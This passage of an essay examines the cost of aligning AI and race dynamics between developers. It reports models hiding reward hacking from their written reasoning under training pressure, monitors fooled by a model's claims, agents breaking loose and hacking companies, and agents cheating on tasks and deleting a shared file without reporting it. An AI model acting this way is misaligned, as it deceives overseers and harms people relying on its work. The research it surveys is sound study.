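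But the same post shows how easily a developer can spoil the evidence. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google describes it in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

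If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the real number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, because their share more than tripled while the total grew by a quarter. In a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The result comes from only one small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

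Anyone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the training was going well. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. This widens the gap between careful and careless developers, because a careless team can use the penalty and report cleaner-looking reasoning with almost no extra work, while a careful team has to leave the reasoning alone and find the causes of the shortcuts.

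Written reasoning may become less useful even when developers leave it alone. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the same kind of behavior.

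Alignment is difficult to check, which adds to the work and makes it hard to know how much is left. A team might have already aligned its model and still spend a year trying to prove it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A careful developer in this position has to keep working or risk releasing a misaligned model, while a competitor that accepts the benchmark results can release its model right away.

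### The first dangerous try

Engineers usually learn from failure. Yudkowsky believes that if people could retry after every AI catastrophe, they would work out how to align a superintelligence within a hundred years. But he points out that they can't retry after an error that kills everyone. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but at some point they will run a system strong enough to do irreversible harm, and their methods will have to work the first time they run it.

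Weaker systems may also fail to show the problems that matter most. An AI that has no chance of overpowering its developers may give no sign of what it would do if it had one, just as a bank could watch a clerk for twenty years without learning what the clerk would do if left alone with an open vault. Yudkowsky also expects that advanced systems will deliberately behave better in order to deceive the people who train them. He guesses that this is roughly the middle problem in order of appearance, which would mean that about half of all the problems will first appear after it does. Anyone who accepts that guess and sees an early form of such deception in the way today's systems respond to tests has to expect many more problems.

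He does think researchers can get some practice by trying to produce the later problems early, in systems too weak to do much harm. For this to be enough, they would have to predict all of the dangerous problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work in the stronger system. Anthropic does some of this, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites its experience with training processes designed to go wrong as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current models.

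The main reply to Yudkowsky is that AI improves in steps, and each step gives a warning through failures small enough to survive. The events of 2026 look much more like this than like a sudden catastrophe. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien 2026), a review of the year since the book of that name came out, gives a pessimistic account of them. According to the review, AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, were drawing attention online by June and started hacking other companies in July. Groups of them worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. An optimist can read the same events as a series of warnings that came while people could still switch everything off. But people were slow to respond. The review says that OpenAI disclosed only part of what had happened at the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that things were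 much worse than the first announcements had implied.

The gradual view also requires a way to tell how close the dangerous level is, which Anthropic tries to provide in its risk report. The report covers February to July 2026 and bases its case on misalignment on eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

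METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

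The review was relatively light, since METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, the review is probably the most informative of the year's findings on the size of the extra work. Safety that depends on limited capabilities lasts only until the next few models arrive. If METR is right, developers have yet to do most of the alignment work that a much stronger system would need, or at least have yet to show that they have done it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, in which case even the small steps would give less warning than optimists hope.

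The companies learned something from the summer's incidents. Anthropic added new tests, stricter monitoring and better-isolated training environments. Cotra writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, to improve safety. Developers should respond this way under the gradual view, but it took time that a less careful rival could have spent on training. It is also hard to know when to speed up again because, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

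## What alignment has cost so far

Most people call the extra work of aligning an AI the alignment tax, and developers can measure part of it on models they have already built. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the term in a talk in San Francisco in August 2019. He described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" (quoted in Wiktionary, *alignment tax*) and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) restates it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned AI instead of an equivalent unaligned one. A developer can measure it by holding the model's abilities fixed and counting the extra resources, or by holding the resources fixed and counting the lost abilities.

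### The parts of the tax

The alignment tax can take the form of lost performance, extra computing power, a later release, or more staff and money. markovial and Dakara, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, warn that the word "tax" misleads people into thinking only of money. A developer can often trade one of these forms for another. Suppose safety training lowers a model's test score by three points. The company can recover the points with a larger training run, or it can wait three months if new methods raise everyone's scores by a point a month. A rich company may be able to pay for the larger run and avoid any delay, while a poor one has to wait.

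With no alignment tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and none. The LessWrong entry *alignment tax* gives Christiano's two responses to anything in between, which are for developers to be willing to accept the tax or for researchers to reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses reducing it by designing algorithms that are easier to align and by converting existing algorithms into aligned ones without losing performance.

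If the tax is zero, the cheapest safe general AI costs the same as the cheapest general AI. Safe AI is then still "at least as hard" to build, but no longer harder, and developers in a race gain nothing by being careless. A negative tax means that the aligned system is cheaper or better than the unaligned one. That can easily happen when the comparison is with a particular unaligned model. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. The subset argument rules out a negative tax against the *best* unaligned system, since a careless rival can copy any alignment method whose benefits exceed its cost. Any measured tax therefore depends heavily on which unaligned model the researchers chose for comparison.

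### InstructGPT

The best-known early measurement comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text, mostly from the web. GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and the researchers then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model rated highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

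The alignment training took very little computing. Training the largest GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is one day's work for a machine that performs a million billion calculations a second. The full alignment training took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% as much, and a simpler version that only imitated the contractors' examples took 4.9, or 0.13%. Even with data collection and experimental runs included, the total cost was a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

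Alignment training gave users a better product. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. In their judgment, alignment training improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger, which amounts to a negative alignment tax.

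InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The researchers reduced all of these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the alignment training. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged on the other tests. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well, because it made the answers worse by the contractors' standards and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

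OpenAI mostly got obedience for its 1.6%. When researchers asked for a toxic answer, InstructGPT gave a much more toxic one than GPT-3. Obedience is the middling kind of safety, in which an AI does what its user intends, and customers gladly pay for it. Even careless companies now do some form of this training, so InstructGPT's negative tax is very weak evidence about the present gap between careful and careless developers.

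### The safety tax on reasoning models

More recent studies found a much larger loss in performance when they tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Alibaba's Qwen, to refuse harmful requests. They compared two training sets of 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning about why to refuse. The reasoning score averages results from a hard mathematics contest, a set of easier mathematics problems and a test of graduate-level science.

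| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had raised the score by about 23 points. DirectRefusal lowered it by 31, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before that training. SafeChain lowered it by only 7, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions. Both methods took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, so almost all of the tax was lost performance.

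DirectRefusal had similar effects on two other reasoning models. SafeChain's effects were more erratic. One model lost only a point on the science test but became hardly any safer, while the other lost eight points and became very slightly more harmful. The SafeChain paper had reported improvements in some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm them.

"Safety" in these experiments means refusing questions that a classifier labels harmful. Huang and colleagues' examples of harmful questions include a request for a Spanish swear word. A model that refuses to swear could have any goals, so the 31-point loss came from a crude kind of refusal training rather than from alignment.

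A good part of the loss also seems to come from clumsy methods. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that training a model on text written by a person or another model harms the model. They had the model restate each safety example in its own words, and kept the original only where the new version rambled or commented on the instructions. On s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, ordinary training with DirectRefusal cut the average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the restated examples cut it only to 48.7%, and the model still averaged 96.3% on three safety tests, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training.

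That recovers about three quarters of the loss and requires only some rewriting. With another set of examples, called STAR-1, it recovered only a fifth. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse effectively, which suggests that the model could already identify what to refuse and that the usual training is far heavier than necessary.

The size of the tax also depends on how safe the model has to be, and measured safety varies from test to test. With a third set of examples, R1-ACT, the model behaved safely in 98.4% of cases on the same three tests, but on a fourth test it still gave harmful answers 40% of the time. A developer who published only the first figure would make the model look almost perfectly safe.

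Other work doesn't settle whether the loss can be eliminated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the fixes reduce the tax but leave a slight drawback. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes three stages of training, with rewards that a program can check, to make models safer without weakening them. It counts the tax as zero whenever reasoning does not get worse. That definition leaves out the computing power and staff time the three stages require, which matter in a race.

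The best evidence against a simple trade-off comes from comparing finished models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study from the Chinese company Huawei, tested 32 models with attacks meant to make them misbehave, and the three safest were all reasoning models. Huang and colleagues had found that reasoning training made Qwen far more harmful, probably because they studied models whose makers had trained them to reason and left safety for later. A developer who teaches a model to reason *about* safety may get both reasoning ability and safety. If so, much of the safety tax comes from adding safety at the end, and it would be largest for developers who put safety off.

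### Whether the strongest models behave better

Doing a job honestly is different from refusing a question. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on reward hacking, or cheating on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

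OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Four models whose weights anyone can download ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models.

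The strongest models do tend to be better behaved, at least on this test, but that doesn't show that alignment requires no sacrifice of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and staff than most of their rivals and can afford to spend heavily on both capability and alignment. Measuring the alignment tax would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the model OpenAI could have built by spending the same effort on capability alone, and no such model is on the market. Cheating also annoys customers, so a low cheating rate partly reflects alignment work that even a careless company would do.

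The figures are also rough. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, though its figure is clearly far below Grok 4.7's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the same pattern in an earlier set of models and did not find it. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend as capability increased. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. AISI thinks training methods, including alignment training, matter a great deal. If so, developers have to work for good behavior and can't expect it to come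 automatically as models get smarter.

A low rate of cheating by agents working alone may also understate how often they cheat in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so once they had seen a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had passed as acceptable work, 94% followed, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. If each of a thousand agents has a 0.8% chance of cheating unprompted, about eight will do so, and the rest may see the results. Making a team of agents honest probably takes more than the solo figures imply.

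### Delay, staff and money

Test scores measure lost performance, but a race depends mainly on time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses "alignment tax" to mean safety testing itself, because testing slows a developer down. GPT-4 is the clearest public example of such a delay. OpenAI said it spent more than six months making the model safer and better aligned after finishing its training in August 2022, and it released the model in March 2023. That delay is a far greater burden than the 1.6% of extra computing the company had reported for InstructGPT. In the earlier example of two teams whose leads vary by up to a year either way, a six-month delay would halve the careful team's chance of finishing first, from 50% to 25%.

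But six months is an upper limit on the delay that safety caused, because some of the same work made GPT-4 more useful, and a careless company would also have needed time to turn a trained model into a product. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many weeks the company would have saved by ignoring safety.

Spending on alignment is just as hard to measure. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year effort to align superintelligence. That would have been a large share, more than ten times InstructGPT's. The company dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. The promise shows what OpenAI thought the problem might require, but not what it spent. Companies can also easily inflate their safety budgets, because an engineer who stops a model from inventing facts also improves the product and can be counted as either safety or product staff.

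Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards took staff time and computing power, but the companies still released the models. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training for safety reasons, which is closer to an alignment tax in the form of delay.

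Checking models is getting slower. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated their results, and AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for this. If that happens, a company has to wait for the testers or release the model on weaker evidence.

### A small tax on models that people can check

The measurements so far are fairly encouraging. Alignment takes little computing power, researchers can undo much of the lost performance, and customers want much of the result. But these measurements all come from models whose work people can still judge. InstructGPT's contractors could read two answers and say which was better. If they had been ranking designs for a new reactor, they might have preferred the one with the clearer diagrams, and the compute figure would still have been 1.6%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their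 approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

Worse, a developer who does too little alignment records a smaller tax. SafeChain appeared to have a small tax compared with DirectRefusal because it left so many harmful answers in place, and the researchers knew this only because they could count them. If nobody could check a system, the results would not show the missing alignment, and the small tax could be mistaken for a success.

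The tax could also grow with capability. Jensen and colleagues capture this in a simple formula:

safety = A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

A is a constant, α measures how well spending on safety works, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as the system improves. In one illustration by Jensen and colleagues, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, so doubling performance takes four times the computing power. To keep safety constant, the developer must multiply safety spending by 4^θ. If θ is 1, safety spending also grows fourfold, so its ratio to performance spending stays the same. If θ is 2, safety spending grows sixteenfold and the ratio quadruples. Starting from InstructGPT's 1.6%, three doublings of performance with θ at 2 would bring safety spending slightly above performance spending. If θ is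 zero or negative, the ratio shrinks. Nobody knows θ for the systems that matter, and Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how safety scales with computing power far less than how performance does.

The natural reply is that alignment methods have kept pace so far. People have predicted trouble at every step since GPT-3, and developers have mostly found a fix with tradeoffs they could accept. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Models also help with the checking. AISI, for example, uses one to search long transcripts for cheating. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on real systems forces alignment research to keep up with progress in machine learning, and the record since 2022 gives that argument some support.

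This is a good reason to expect a bearable alignment tax on the next model or two, but a weaker one for systems far beyond human judgement, because people were able to check every success recorded so far. AISI warns that its combination of human review and AI monitors may become less effective as models improve. It would prefer that developers train models not to cheat, but doubts that this will be easy, since every model it tested still tried to cheat even though the behavior had been public knowledge for more than a year.

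## How competition turns the extra cost into risk

Even a small alignment tax can end in disaster if rivals keep undercutting each other on safety. The earlier example left this out, because each of the two teams decided how much safety work to do without regard to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model in which teams do react to each other. It began as a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published it in 2016.

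### Two teams

In the model, each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its skill minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that team's safety level affects the outcome. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

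A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.2. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the rival overtake. If it chooses safety s, the rival has to go below s − 0.2 to win. Winning that way is worth almost s − 0.2 to the rival, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore stays behind as long as:

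s − 0.2 ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2/e

So the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6, the rival could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to the rival than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If e is 1, the leader chooses only 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader takes complete precautions and there is no risk.

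In the model, the more skilled team always wins, so rivalry affects only how dangerous that team's AI is. If the teams are equally skilled, any enmity makes disaster certain, which suggests that the model exaggerates the risk.

### More teams and more information

Nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be, so Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's skill at random from between zero and some maximum. They worked out the overall risk for teams that know everyone's skill, only their own, or nobody's. If the maximum is 1, so that skill matters as much as cutting corners, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

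| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams raise the risk in this model, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together, which leaves the leader less room for safety. The exception is when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. With a maximum skill of 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

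More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that doesn't know has no particular reason to think that a small cut in safety will win the race, and if it was going to win anyway, the cut makes its AI more dangerous. Teams that find out they are nearly tied cut safety much more.

This result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed the rule in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), so that a small lead in performance only improves the odds of winning. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart and more if they learn that they are close. As Jensen and colleagues summarize the work, revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in bitter races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.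 Luck plays a large part in real AI development, so the case for keeping rivals ignorant of each other's capabilities looks weak.

### How many firms, and how much computing power

Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams where possible and building trust between the rest, writing that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". Economists have since studied market structure in more detail, and they disagree about the numbers.

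*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed, and general AI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom. Firms expect to gain from achieving general AI if there are fewer than a critical number of them, but with more firms, they race even though they expect to end up worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

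The same cutoff determines whether extra resources can make general AI safer. More resources for each firm always bring general AI closer. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because a firm that isn't under too much pressure puts some of them toward safety. In a crowded market, they increase the danger. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire if only a few firms are left.

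*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, found that two rivals are usually the worst case and that adding more makes everybody less reckless. In its model, each developer chooses how much to restrain its technology. The least restrained developer determines the risk of catastrophe, and everyone's relative strength determines the odds of winning. With ten rivals, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is unlikely to change who wins, but it endangers itself as much as it would with one rival. The result holds if developers value winning much less than survival. The model also ignores the resources that safety takes up, which are central to the 2026 model. A single developer is safest in all of these models, but they don't settle whether five are worse than two.

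Polborn also found that all developers end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. A developer gains nothing by being more careful than the rest, because the risk stays the same while its own chance of winning falls.

A government might try to slow everybody down by making computing power more expensive. Jensen and colleagues found that this helps only if θ, their measure of how fast safety gets harder as performance improves, is high enough. Suppose, in their square-root illustration, that a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, and that a higher price makes it halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 1, the odds stay the same. If θ is 2, they improve to about 5.7 to 1, because a weaker AI is so much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 3.4 to 1.

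Small subsidies can also backfire. A subsidy large enough to put one developer too far ahead for rivals to catch up makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can stop worrying about speed. But a small subsidy to a developer who is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. Helping a laggard catch up often does too, if safety gets much harder as performance improves. This fits the two-team example, where the leader's safety depended on the size of its lead.

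### Racing at a loss

Tan takes the idea of racing at a loss further. Suppose that deploying a general AI costs 10 and that the AI turns out safe half the time. A safe AI is worth 60, all of which goes to whoever deploys first, while an unsafe one causes every developer a loss of 100. The first developer to deploy can expect half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10, which is a loss of 30. A developer that lets its rival deploy first gets none of the 60 but still faces the same risk of losing 100, for an expected loss of 50, so it does better by deploying first.

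Both developers face the same expected loss of 50 from a disaster, so it doesn't affect the comparison between going first and going second. In this example, going first is better than going second whenever a safe AI is worth more than 20, but it is only worthwhile in itself above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If a disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the region would run from 20 to 1,020. In this model, a worse disaster makes the race more of a mistake but doesn't deter anyone from racing.

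Developers who think they are safer than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose a developer gives itself a 50% chance of building a safe AI and its rival 40%. Going first lowers its expected disaster costs by 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy an AI even if it expected no profit from it. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

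The comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, in which case neither developer would lose anything. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers can choose restraint before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the risk from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the race has already begun, so each developer has to assume that the other will go ahead. That reply is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the algebra. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes other models, by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan, in which rivals may hold back together.

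### When rules help and when they harm

Developers usually make many decisions about safety. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. In the model, developers gradually copy the behavior that earns their competitors the most.

If the final prize matters much more than the earnings along the way, two thresholds determine the outcome. An all-unsafe group reaches the prize s times as fast as an all-safe group and keeps it with probability 1 − p, so it does better if s(1 − p) is greater than 1. At s = 1.5, the risk p must be below 33%.

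Developers' actual behavior depends on how each choice fares against both safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. Adding the two cases together, the unsafe developer gets three times as much, and gets it s times as fast. Unsafe behavior therefore spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% when s is 1.5.

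When the risk is between 33% and 78%, everybody would be better off if all developers were careful, but competition pushes them to neglect safety, so rules can help. Above 78%, developers are careful anyway and rules add nothing. Below 33%, rules hold back progress that would have benefited the developers. If the prize is very far off, developers can even take too little risk.

Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the racers, so "benefited" here refers only to them. They report that the results hold when a setback also hits other racers, but their measure excludes people outside the race. A 30% chance of losing might be a sensible gamble for a company if only the prize were at stake, but not if losing meant that everyone died.

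In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues modeled a race in which some developers have many more connections than others, as in real industries. This unevenness made unsafe behavior much less common and rules less necessary. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected firms.

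### People and language models play the game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play a version of this race online in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead when the game ended won 100 points but could then lose everything. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

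In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 in the version with the 10% maximum, 27 in the 60% version and only 7 in the 90% version. Even so, people played Unsafe about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. Neither result matched the predictions the researchers had registered in advance.

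Looking for other patterns, the researchers then found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. The evidence for the first pattern is fairly strong, but the evidence for the second is borderline in some analyses. The researchers found both patterns afterwards, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. If the patterns hold up, a developer's fear of a rival may matter more than its attitude to danger.

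Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People also varied far more than the models. The researchers sorted the games into eleven typical patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

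These figures are much better evidence about the effect of prompts than about which model would run an AI company most safely. Adding a sentence about the company's executive changed the results greatly. When GPT-5-nano was leading in games with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time with a cautious executive and 63% with a risk-loving one. The models may also have failed to follow the game. The researchers tested this thoroughly on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Stronger models would surely do better.

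### How far the assumptions hold

Most of the frightening results assume that one winner takes everything. In the suicide region example, the region disappears once the second developer's share of the value reaches about 45%, but a share below 40% does not narrow it at all. In Polborn's model, all the developers have a product to sell, but they still become extremely reckless if a small technical advantage is decisive enough. So the number of winners matters less than how much a small lead is worth. At the moment, several companies sell general-purpose models of similar ability, and a lead of a few months wins customers but not control of the world. That could change if AI begins to improve itself much faster.

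Companies may even wait too long to release AI when second place is worth having. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms sometimes release AI too early in order to be first, and sometimes hold back so that a rival bears the burden of finding the dangers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies races between states and finds that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

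Another assumption in the models is that making AI safer slows its development. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new AI models has instead given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. The measurements on InstructGPT support this for the kinds of alignment that customers notice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that companies that build products on a language model tend to invest more in safety when they compete, but the company that supplies the model may invest too little because others get part of the benefit. Neither argument covers harm to people who are not customers, which is the kind of danger that worries safety researchers most.

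The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model fear causing a disaster, but at e = 1 they mind losing just as much. Suppose a team instead rated its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −10. Its enmity on the model's scale would be only 0.09, and a lead of 0.2 would let it take complete precautions. The same fear would change nothing in Tan's model, because developers there face the same risk whoever goes first. In Armstrong's model, the second team can overtake only by being less safe, so its restraint protects everyone. Which model describes a company depends on whether the world would be any safer if that company held back.

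People have sometimes considered stopping a project for fear that it would cause a disaster. Polborn recounts how the physicist Arthur Compton learned in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton wrote that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. He decided that the project should stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and work went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the real question was whether the physicists had the right theory. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb had the wrong theory, and it exploded with two and a half times the force they had calculated.

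### Whether "race" is the right word

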